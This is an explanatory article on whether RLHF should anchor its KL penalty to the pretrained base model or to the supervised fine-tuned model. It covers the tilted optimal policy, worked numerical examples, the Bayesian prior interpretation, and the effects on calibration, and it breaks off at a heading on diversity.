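# Choosing the reference policy for reinforcement learning from human feedback: the pretrained base model or the supervised fine-tuned model

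## The two candidates and the job of a reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted preference. Most versions of the method also hold the language model back: the training objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed earlier model. That fixed model is the reference policy, or anchor. (A policy, in reinforcement learning, is any rule for choosing actions. Here the action is a response and the policy is a language model.)

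Developers usually have two earlier models to choose from. The base model has learned only to predict text from a large corpus. The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model is the base model after further training on demonstrations of the desired responses. The two behave very differently, and the penalty keeps the final model close to whichever one the developers choose.

### From text predictor to assistant

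Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large amount of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model that went through RLHF and related training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

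Supervised fine-tuning comes next, using the same next-token prediction as pretraining but on different text. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3, and trained the model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Then comes the reward model, which turns human comparisons into a score. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine responses to a prompt, asked for a ranking and split each ranking into pairs. The reward model learns a score r such that

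P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a labeler prefers A, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Only differences matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in the early work, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. This stage needs prompts but no new human labels. InstructGPT's runs used 256,000 responses to about 31,000 distinct prompts.

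The reward model only estimates human preference, from a limited set of comparisons. Overoptimization means continuing to raise the estimated score after the responses have stopped improving. A penalty for moving away from a reference model limits this, because the scores are most reliable on responses like those in the reward model's training data, and a well-chosen reference mostly produces such responses.

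Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same reward model with penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse than the reward model predicted, and under the strongest optimization the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

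### What the penalty measures

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

The divergence is the average log ratio of an outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q, with outcomes drawn from P. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

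Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, a direct answer and a ramble, and that the policy in training gives the direct answer 95% of the time. Against a reference that gives it 90% of the time, the divergence is

0.95 · ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.02 nats.

Against a reference that gives it only 10% of the time, the same policy is much further away:

0.95 · ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.90) ≈ 1.99 nats.

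These numbers are invented, but an SFT model would look something like the reference that usually answers, and a base model like the one that usually rambles. The policy is the same in both lines, but its distance from the reference grows more than a hundredfold from the first to the second.

The order of the two distributions also affects the result. Swapping them in the second calculation gives 2.38 nats instead of 1.99. RLHF normally puts the policy first, an arrangement known as reverse KL, so the average is taken over the policy's own samples. Lambert explains that this makes the penalty large where the new model puts substantial probability on responses that are improbable under the reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, points out that in the extreme case, where a response has zero probability under the reference, the policy cannot produce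 it at all.

The training objective combines the two quantities:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL divergence from the reference. When β is zero, the objective is reward alone, while a very large β keeps the policy close to the reference. The policy that maximises this objective is the reference reweighted towards high-reward responses.

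Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training code estimates the penalty from samples. The policy generates a response, and the policy and reference model each compute the log-probability of every token in it. The code multiplies the difference by β and subtracts it from the reward. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the penalty applies at every token, while the reward model scores only the finished response.

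Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, so the penalty in the two-response example would be 0.04 points of reward with the rambling reference and almost zero with the other. Real responses contain many tokens, and the log-ratios add up. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published an early application of the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They aimed for a total divergence of 10 nats when training for cheerful text and 6 nats for vividly descriptive text, in continuations of about 24 tokens. During training, they raised β when the measured divergence exceeded the target and lowered it when the divergence fell short, by at most 2% a step.

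Stiennon and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a guard against overoptimization and also as an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration and deters the policy from collapsing to a single kind of output. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, the penalty was part of the task. Labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, and the experimenters relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When the penalty is used this way, the choice of reference policy matters because the reference has to supply whatever the reward leaves out.

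### One model, three roles

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the canonical arrangement, in which a single SFT model has three roles. It generates the pairs of responses that people compare, it is the initial policy for reinforcement learning, and a frozen copy of it is the reference policy. Descriptions of RLHF easily conflate these roles, so readers can mistake a claim about starting from the SFT model for a claim about using it as the reference policy.

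The initial policy determines which responses the run samples at first, and therefore what it can learn from. The reference policy is the model from which the trained policy's distance is measured throughout the run. The model that generated the responses in the comparison data determines which kinds of responses the reward model can score reliably.

Developers have separated that third role from the others most often. Stiennon and colleagues collected summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and various baselines. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised models, and some came from models already trained with PPO. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on the original model's output with one that they kept retraining on fresh samples from the policy. Fresh samples helped with summarization, at least in the labelers' judgement,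 but made little difference to the style tasks.

The initial policy and the reference can also be different models. The objective uses only the reference's log-probability for each token the policy generates, so any model with the same vocabulary can serve as the reference. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* anchors its first round of training to the SFT model and each later round to the checkpoint from the round before. A run can likewise start from the SFT model and anchor to the base model.

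Such a run starts with a nonzero penalty, whereas the penalty starts at zero when one model is both the initial policy and the reference. In the invented example, an SFT model that answers directly 90% of the time starts 1.76 nats from a base model that does so 10% of the time. Early in training, the penalty would then push partly towards undoing the supervised stage.

The choice of reference policy also affects how well the reward model can score the policy's outputs. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that the penalty is needed because reward models typically learn from the reference model's own outputs, so a policy that drifts leaves the region they cover. If the comparisons came from an SFT model, a base-model anchor pulls the policy towards text that was rare in the reward model's training data. This is a good reason to prefer the SFT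 anchor, but it depends on which model produced the comparisons, and it weakens once developers gather them from several models or collect new ones during training.

An early experiment showed how much the starting model can matter. Ziegler and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train summarization models from GPT-2, a base model, and from a version of it first trained on human-written summaries. The model trained from GPT-2 copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, compared with 6% and 30% for the model trained from the supervised version. The model trained from GPT-2 was also more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model and judged 26 of its Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries free of unsupported statements, compared with 11 and 20 for the other model. The comparison does not separate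 the effect of the starting point from that of the anchor, and few experiments of the period tried to.

A separate reference policy requires keeping a second, frozen model in memory throughout the run. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) lists the policy, the reference, the reward model and a critic (a model that predicts future reward) among the models PPO must hold in memory at once. For the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters at two bytes each, the frozen copy alone takes about 350 gigabytes, and it must process every sampled response. Anchoring to the initial policy also requires a frozen copy, because the policy's weights change during training and the original weights must stay available for comparison. Replacing an SFT reference with a base model of the same size therefore takes no more memory or computation,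 though anchoring to both at once would.

### History: the first anchors

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI's researchers moved the anchor from the base model to a fine-tuned one. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues started from and anchored to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, changed only by a lower sampling temperature, which concentrates probability on the likelier tokens. For the style tasks, they first trained GPT-2 further on BookCorpus, a collection of books, which adapted it to a new kind of text without showing it demonstrations of cheerful or descriptive writing. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned their models on human-written Reddit summaries and used the result as both initial policy and reference. InstructGPT kept that arrangement. Its main text describes the anchor as "the SFT model", but according to its appendix, the reinforcement-learning runs used a different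 fine-tuned model from the SFT baseline in the paper's comparisons. The baseline was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while the model used as initial policy and reference was trained for two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, so the best-known SFT anchor was probably closer to the base model than its name suggests.

### The default in 2025 and 2026

Recent textbooks describe the SFT model as the usual reference policy, but not the only possible one. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026, and writes that the reference is "most often the instruction tuned model" but can be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it as "usually the supervised fine-tuned model". *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) is unusual in naming both candidates, describing the reference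 as a frozen copy of either the SFT model or the pretrained base model.

Other authors write as if the base model were the usual reference policy. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), for instance, describes the penalty as a way to keep the tuned model close to the pretrained one. This is weak evidence that practice differs, because the paper is theoretical and one of the examples it cites is InstructGPT, whose reference policy was a supervised fine-tuned model.

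Cha and Cho (2025) write in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that practice "almost always anchors" to the initial SFT model, and that researchers have worked on how to regularise while taking the reference itself as given. They also describe a second habit, anchoring to a distilled model, which is a smaller model trained to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. They attribute this habit to lower cost, the wish for a compact final product and the ready supply of such models. Convenience probably explains much of the SFT default as well, since the SFT model is already loaded as the starting point and the penalty for moving away from it begins at zero.

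Some developers now avoid choosing a reference policy by leaving out the KL penalty. According to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, algorithms for reinforcement fine-tuning have gradually dropped the penalty since DAPO, a 2025 method that did without it, on the grounds that it restricts performance. The same paper cites a contrary result from ProRL, another 2025 method, in which the penalty helped balance exploration and exploitation. Developers who keep the penalty still have to choose whether it measures distance from the pretrained base model or from the supervised fine-tuned model.

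## How the reference shapes the trained model

For any given reward and KL coefficient β, the penalised objective has exactly one optimal policy, given by a short formula. The formula separates the reward's effect on the trained model from the reference's effect, so we can use it to work out what changes when developers replace an SFT anchor with a base-model anchor.

### The tilted policy

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

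J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Both sums average over the policy's own responses, so the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

The denominator is the reference's probability for a response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Over all responses these products add up to some total Z, which is generally not one. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution, the tilted policy:

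π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting it into the objective leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, so the best policy is π*, and any other policy scores lower on the penalised objective by β times its divergence from π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, takes this identity as a reason to view the objective primarily as matching a target distribution and only secondarily as maximising reward.

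*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. An intermediate step shows that, at the optimum, the reward minus the penalty, r(y) − β · log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ), is the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for the rest, producing that response more often would increase the objective.

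Rearranging this condition expresses the reward in terms of the policy and the reference. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used that expression to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's optimum is the same tilted policy as RLHF's, so the choice of reference affects it in the same way. When no SFT model was available, Rafailov and colleagues made a reference by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, rather than using the base model, to bring the reference closer to whatever model had produced the data.

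Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly for a real language model. It cancels, however, from the ratio of two responses' probabilities:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

The trained model's odds are the reference's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward.

### What the reward can and cannot change

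If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor is one, and their relative probability stays the same as under the reference for every value of β. If the reference produces one good answer twelve times as often as another with the same reward, the trained model does too, even if the labelers had no preference between them.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats the reference's influence on the trained policy as a defect. It compares the trained policy's probability for one of two responses with the reward model's estimate of how often people prefer that response. At β = 1, the two agree only if the reference gives both responses equal probability. If the reference gives one response less than half of their combined probability, that response's share in the trained policy is lower than the reward model's estimate. Replacing the KL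 divergence with another from the same broad family does not remove the discrepancy, because the discrepancy comes from having a reference at all.

Whether this is a bias depends on what the developer wants. Equal rewards for two answers imply that people have no overall preference between them, but not that a model should give each answer half the time. Rafailov and colleagues make a related point about imitation, that a model should have learned of a misconception that half of people hold but should not assert it in half its answers. A developer who does want variety among equally good answers has to get it from the reference or change the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the objective by dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome. This removes the pressure to concentrate on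 a few outcomes, so the KL term sets only how closely the policy follows the reference.

When the rewards differ, a response that is less likely under the reference can catch up. To reach equal probability it needs a reward lead of

β · ln(ratio of the reference probabilities).

If the reference makes a response twelve times less likely than its rival, the response needs 1.24 extra points of reward at β = 0.5, or 0.62 at β = 0.25, to become as likely as the rival after training. Ratios between long responses can be much larger. If a 200-token response is on average half a nat less likely per token than its rival, the total difference is 100 nats. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the response then needs two extra points, which on the reward model's logistic scale means that labelers would prefer it about 88% of the time.

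Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, describe the extreme case for OAPL, a recent method whose target is also a tilted reference. They say it can preserve or reweight the kinds of output the reference already produces, but cannot add new ones. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice the limit depends on how much reward a response would need to become likely.

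The reference also determines how much of the KL divergence comes from changes in format. If we sort responses into answers and non-answers, the divergence splits into two parts. One part measures the change in the share of answers, and the other measures the changes within each group. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove this decomposition for mixtures whose components do not overlap. A base model that rarely answers questions needs a large increase in its share of answers before the reward can improve their quality.

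### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. A and B are good answers and earn a reward of 1. C is a padded answer typical of the demonstrations and earns 0. D is a non-answer that continues the prompt and earns −1. The probabilities and rewards are invented, but they reflect how the two models usually differ. The base model mostly continues the prompt, while the SFT model nearly always answers, strongly favors one good answer, and tends to pad.

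At β = 0.5, the exponential factors are 7.39 for A and B, 1 for C and 0.135 for D. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by these factors gives 0.739, 0.739, 0.050 and 0.102, which add up to 1.629. Dividing each by that total gives the second row of the table.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | KL from its reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Base anchor, β = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
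| Base anchor, β = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 1.58 |
| SFT model | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0 |
| SFT anchor, β = 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.0003 | 0.23 |
| SFT anchor, β = 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.000005 | 0.38 |

At β = 0.5, the model trained with the base anchor fails to answer 6% of the time, which would be a serious fault in an assistant. The model trained with the SFT anchor almost never fails to answer, and its average reward is higher, at 0.93 against 0.84. Halving β to 0.25 reduces the base-anchored model's non-answers to about 0.1% and raises both models' average reward to 0.99.

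Halving β leaves the ratio of A to B under the SFT anchor at 12 to 1. Non-answers and padding receive less reward, so a lower β lets the policy drop them. A and B receive the same reward, so their ratio stays the same at any β above zero. A developer who watched only the reward would see no difference between the two policies at β = 0.25, even though the SFT-anchored one rarely gives B, a perfectly good answer.

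The example favours the base model by assuming that it produces A and B equally often. If the base model also favoured A by 12 to 1, anchoring to it would preserve that ratio too. Measurements are needed to tell whether real base models spread their probability more evenly over good answers than SFT models do.

### Why equal β or equal KL does not mean equal freedom

In the table, a β of 0.5 produces a divergence of 1.20 nats when the reference is the base model and 0.23 when it is the SFT model. The difference comes mostly from format. With the base model as the reference, raising the share of answers from 25% to 94% accounts for 1.08 of the 1.20 nats, and the shift from padded answers to good ones accounts for the other 0.12. With the SFT model as the reference, the share of answers hardly changes and accounts for less than 0.01 nats, so almost all of the divergence comes from replacing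 padded answers with good ones.

Holding the KL divergence equal does not make the comparison fair either. Under the base anchor, we can lower the divergence to 0.23 nats by raising β to about 1.4, but the policy still produces the non-answer 44% of the time. Under the SFT anchor, we cannot raise the divergence to 1.20 nats by lowering β. As β approaches zero, the policy stops producing C and D, and its divergence rises only to −ln(0.65), or 0.43 nats, where 0.65 is the SFT model's combined probability for A and B. The corresponding ceiling for the base anchor is −ln(0.20), or 1.61 nats.

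The choice of anchor affects the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used, which adjusts β during training to hold the divergence at a target. With a target of 1.20 nats, the controller would settle at β = 0.5 under the base anchor. Under the SFT anchor, the optimum's divergence is below that target at every β, so the controller would keep lowering β until the penalty had almost disappeared. A KL target that works for one anchor can therefore be far too tight or too loose for the other.

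A small divergence from the SFT model does not imply a small divergence from the base model either. The SFT model in the example is 1.65 nats from the base model, further than any base-anchored optimum, because supervised fine-tuning also taught it padding and a lean towards A, neither of which earns reward. The policy with the SFT anchor at β = 0.5 is 0.23 nats from the SFT model and 1.85 nats from the base model.

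### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalises to give the posterior. Here the reference is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood.

They assume that rewards are never positive, so that the likelihood is a valid probability. This doesn't change the optimum, which depends only on differences in reward. In the worked example, subtracting 1 from every reward gives A and B a score of 0, C a score of −1 and D a score of −2. At β = 0.5 the likelihoods are then 1, 1, 0.135 and 0.018. The base model's prior for D is 7.5 times its prior for A, but the evidence favors A by a factor of about 55, so A ends up about 7 times as probable as D. A smaller β makes the evidence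 stronger. Conversely, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that under a strong penalty (a large β), the reward updates the prior only modestly.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for any β. According to the paper, the result was already known in research on control as inference, and mathematically it is the standard justification for variational inference. Variational inference approximates a posterior that is too complicated to compute by searching for the closest distribution within a manageable family. Here the family consists of the distributions that the network can represent, and the closest is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*).

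Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. This would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly, so a better reward model would not prevent it. They also note that methods which minimise a divergence from a target but are not equivalent to reinforcement learning work well, while reinforcement learning without the divergence term degenerates. They therefore attribute the method's success to the divergence.

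The most useful part of their argument for choosing an anchor is that it separates specifying the distribution the developer wants from approximating it. Choosing between the base model and the SFT model is part of specifying it. An SFT anchor keeps the demonstrations in the prior, which the reward then updates. With a base-model anchor, the optimum depends only on the pretrained model and the reward, so the demonstrations affect it only if they influenced the reward model. Developers have a reason to keep the demonstrations in the prior if they regard them as good evidence about desirable answers, and a reason to leave them out if they think the demonstrations mainly taught the answer format, along with some unwanted habits. Leaving them out means teaching the format again through the reward, with the KL penalty that the example illustrates.

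The Bayesian reading implies that neither prior is neutral, but it does not settle which is better, and its authors say it offers limited guidance on practical settings. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites this reading to explain why a base model used as the reference influences the final model so much, including through biases in the base model's internet training text.

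### Right-or-wrong rewards

For mathematics and programming, developers often use a verifiable reward, which is 1 if a check accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The tilted policy then gives all correct answers the same multiplier, so they stay in the same proportions to one another as in the reference, and only the total share of correct answers changes.

Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference restricted to correct answers. Each correct answer's probability becomes π_ref(y)/s, where s is the reference's success rate, and every wrong answer's becomes zero. Sampling from the reference and discarding wrong answers until a correct one appears gives the same distribution without any training. With a success rate of 10%, that takes ten attempts on average.

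This policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference, −ln(s), of all the policies that are always correct. That is 2.30 nats for a reference that is right 10% of the time and 0.69 nats for one that is right half the time. If supervised training has raised the success rate, the divergence therefore has a lower ceiling with the SFT reference, as it did in the four-response example.

When β is exactly zero, the objective rates all always-correct policies equally, including one that has memorised a single answer. With any positive β, the penalty favours the always-correct policy that keeps the reference's mix of correct answers. Even when β is tiny and the reference barely affects the success rate, it still determines that mix. In the four-response example, as β approaches zero, the trained policy approaches an even split between A and B under the base anchor and a 92% to 8% split under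 the SFT anchor.

Dymetman also calculates the β needed for a chosen success rate m:

β = 1 / [ ln( m/(1 − m) ) + ln( (1 − s)/s ) ].

A reference that starts at a 10% success rate needs β = 0.23 to reach 90%, while one that starts at 50% needs β = 0.45. A reference already at 90% needs no training, which corresponds to an infinite β. He recommends fixing the target success rate when comparing references, because a fixed β mixes the effect of the target with the strength of the starting model. His paper does not compare base and SFT anchors experimentally, but anyone who does can apply his advice by setting β separately for each anchor so that both reach the same success rate, and then examining how their correct answers differ.

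### From the optimum to a real training run

The tilted policy depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on the initial policy, so in theory a run that starts from the SFT model and one that starts from the base model reach the same result if they use the same reference. But the starting point matters in real runs because the model gets a limited number of updates and learns only from the responses it samples.

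Suppose a run in the four-response example starts from the SFT model, with the base model as its anchor and β = 0.5. At the first step, the score of each sampled response is its reward minus β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. The scores are 0.10 for A, 1.35 for B, −0.96 for C and 1.16 for D. D, the non-answer, scores far above the good answer A because the SFT model produces D much less often than the optimal policy would. B scores highest, and its probability has to rise to 45%, but the policy initially produces it only 5% of the time. With real responses, any particular good answer may have a tiny probability, so the run may never sample the ones that the base anchor would favour.

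The network may also be unable to represent the target. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 sequences, and the reference is correct about 35% of the time. He trains a restricted policy whose third token can depend only on the second, so it cannot generally enforce the match. At β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences in which all the tokens are the same. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on a single sequence. The ideal target gives about half its probability to the six correct sequences whose tokens are not all the same, which the trained policy rarely produces. Other policies in the same restricted family come much closer to the target.

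Lifting the restriction did not fully solve the problem. A policy able to represent the target still collapsed when Dymetman trained it from the reference with a very small β. Starting instead from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome depended on where training started as well as on the objective.

The experiment is tiny, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction with no formal guarantee. If the mechanism also holds in large models, it weakens the case for using the base model as the reference. A base model with a low success rate needs a smaller β to reach a given level of accuracy, and training is most likely to miss the varied optimum and settle on a few answers when β is small. The even split between A and B in the table is the optimum of the objective, and an actual run could produce a much less even one.

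The formula also describes little of the course of training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a threshold. At a given divergence, the penalty yields a higher learned reward but no higher true reward. PPO also already limits how far the policy can move in a single step. These points matter most when the anchor and the initial policy are different models, because stopping early keeps the policy near its initial model, whatever the anchor. A short run from SFT weights with a base-model anchor could therefore still produce A far more often than B.

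## Calibration and diversity

If supervised fine-tuning destroys a property of the base model, using the SFT model as the reference policy cannot protect that property, though using the base model might. If the property survives supervised fine-tuning but disappears during reinforcement learning, the choice of reference matters less because both models have it. The evidence so far suggests that supervised fine-tuning preserves most of the base model's calibration but removes much of its diversity.

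### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% probability are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average departure from this. We sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

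ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If it gets 80% of the first group right and 60% of the second, its ECE is 0.6 · 0.10 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.06. A model can have a low ECE without knowing much. For example, if it assigns 50% probability to each of two answers on questions where each is right half the time, its ECE is zero.

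Calibration is easiest to study on multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single token and the model's probability for that token is its confidence. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI found that post-training made the pretrained model's calibration worse on such questions. The comparison treated post-training as a single step, so it does not show whether the supervised stage or the reinforcement learning caused this. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) as further evidence that aligned models are overconfident on multiple-choice questions. They add that a higher sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, corrects this well for single-token answers but quickly degrades longer text.

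### Which stage breaks calibration

Longer answers need a different measure of confidence, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those that gave the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is right. They ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, a variant of ECE that smooths over confidence levels.

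Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, even below a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effects of the training stages by comparing three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The base and SFT models were better calibrated, and the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. If this run used the SFT model as its reference, as is usual for DPO, the trained model lost calibration even though its reference was fairly well calibrated.

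Their explanation is based on the training loss, cross-entropy, which penalises a model for assigning low probability to the text that actually follows. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of its top answer on all of them. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it should already have made any such correction that is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no correction of this kind would reduce its loss. The explanation still depends on the plausible assumption that pretraining finds the easy corrections. It also applies to supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss, at least for questions like those in the demonstrations. It does not apply to DPO or reinforcement learning, where a model can improve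 its score by becoming overconfident.

The correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to reach each answer. It can do this for "What is the capital of France?" but often not for a mathematics problem that it works through step by step. Base models were also miscalibrated (underconfident) when they worked step by step. On grade-school problems, the most common answer among a base model's samples was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of them. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately. A policy anchored to the base model can therefore inherit good calibration for direct answers, but much less for step-by-step reasoning.

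This is the clearest evidence on calibration by stage, but the three-way comparison covers only one 7-billion-parameter model lineage and used DPO, not PPO. Within those limits, it gives developers little reason to choose the base model as the reference for its calibration, because the SFT model retains most of that calibration.

### Why a calibrated anchor is not enough

Neither anchor guarantees a calibrated result. Take a question to which the reference gives one answer with 70% probability and another with 30%, and suppose the reference is calibrated, so the likelier answer is right on 70% of such questions. Let the reward be one point higher for the likelier answer, and let β be 0.5. The tilted policy multiplies the odds by exp(1/0.5), or 7.39:

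(0.70 / 0.30) · 7.39 ≈ 17.2,

which is a split of about 94.5% to 5.5%. The likelier answer is still right only 70% of the time, so the trained model is overconfident by nearly 25 percentage points. The calculation uses nothing about the reference except its 70:30 split, so a base model and an SFT model with the same split lead to the same overconfidence.

Raising β reduces the distortion. To keep the more likely answer at 75% or below, β has to be about 4. At that strength, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies any response's odds by only 1.28. A penalty that strong would also prevent most of the improvements the developers wanted from the reward.

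The example assumes that the reward model is no better than the reference at identifying the right answer. If it instead scored the right answer one point higher on every question, the probability of the initially less likely answer would rise from 30% to 76% on the questions where that answer was right. The average probability of the right answer across all questions would rise from 58% to 89%, so part of the extra confidence would be justified. Real reward models presumably lie between these two cases. On new questions, the trained model has to rely on what it has learned, without a reward model to correct it.

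Slocum and colleagues derive a similar result from labelers' preferences. If the reference makes two responses equally likely and 80% of people prefer the first, the reward model scores the first higher by ln 4. At β = 0.1, the trained policy's odds of giving the first response rather than the second become 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. They also expect any policy of this form to be poorly calibrated, because it is confident about nearly every response, whether or not the response is accurate.

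Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty in two. One term rewards the policy for spreading its probability (entropy, with weight α), and the other penalises responses that are improbable under the reference (cross-entropy, with weight β). The optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α ),

which is the ordinary tilted policy raised to the power β/α and renormalised. Ordinary RLHF is the case where α equals β. A larger α works like a higher temperature applied to whole responses, and unlike temperature applied token by token, it keeps the responses in the same order of probability. In the example, keeping β at 0.5 and setting α to 1 reduces the 94.5% to about 81%.

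With α at about 1.68, the split returns to 70:30, but the same setting would turn a calibrated 90:10 split with the same one-point reward gap into about 78:22. A single setting can therefore reduce overconfidence on average, but it cannot restore the reference's calibration on every question. Slocum and colleagues tried the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct and reported less overconfidence and better calibration on standard multiple-choice tests.

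### How much diversity supervised fine-tuning removes

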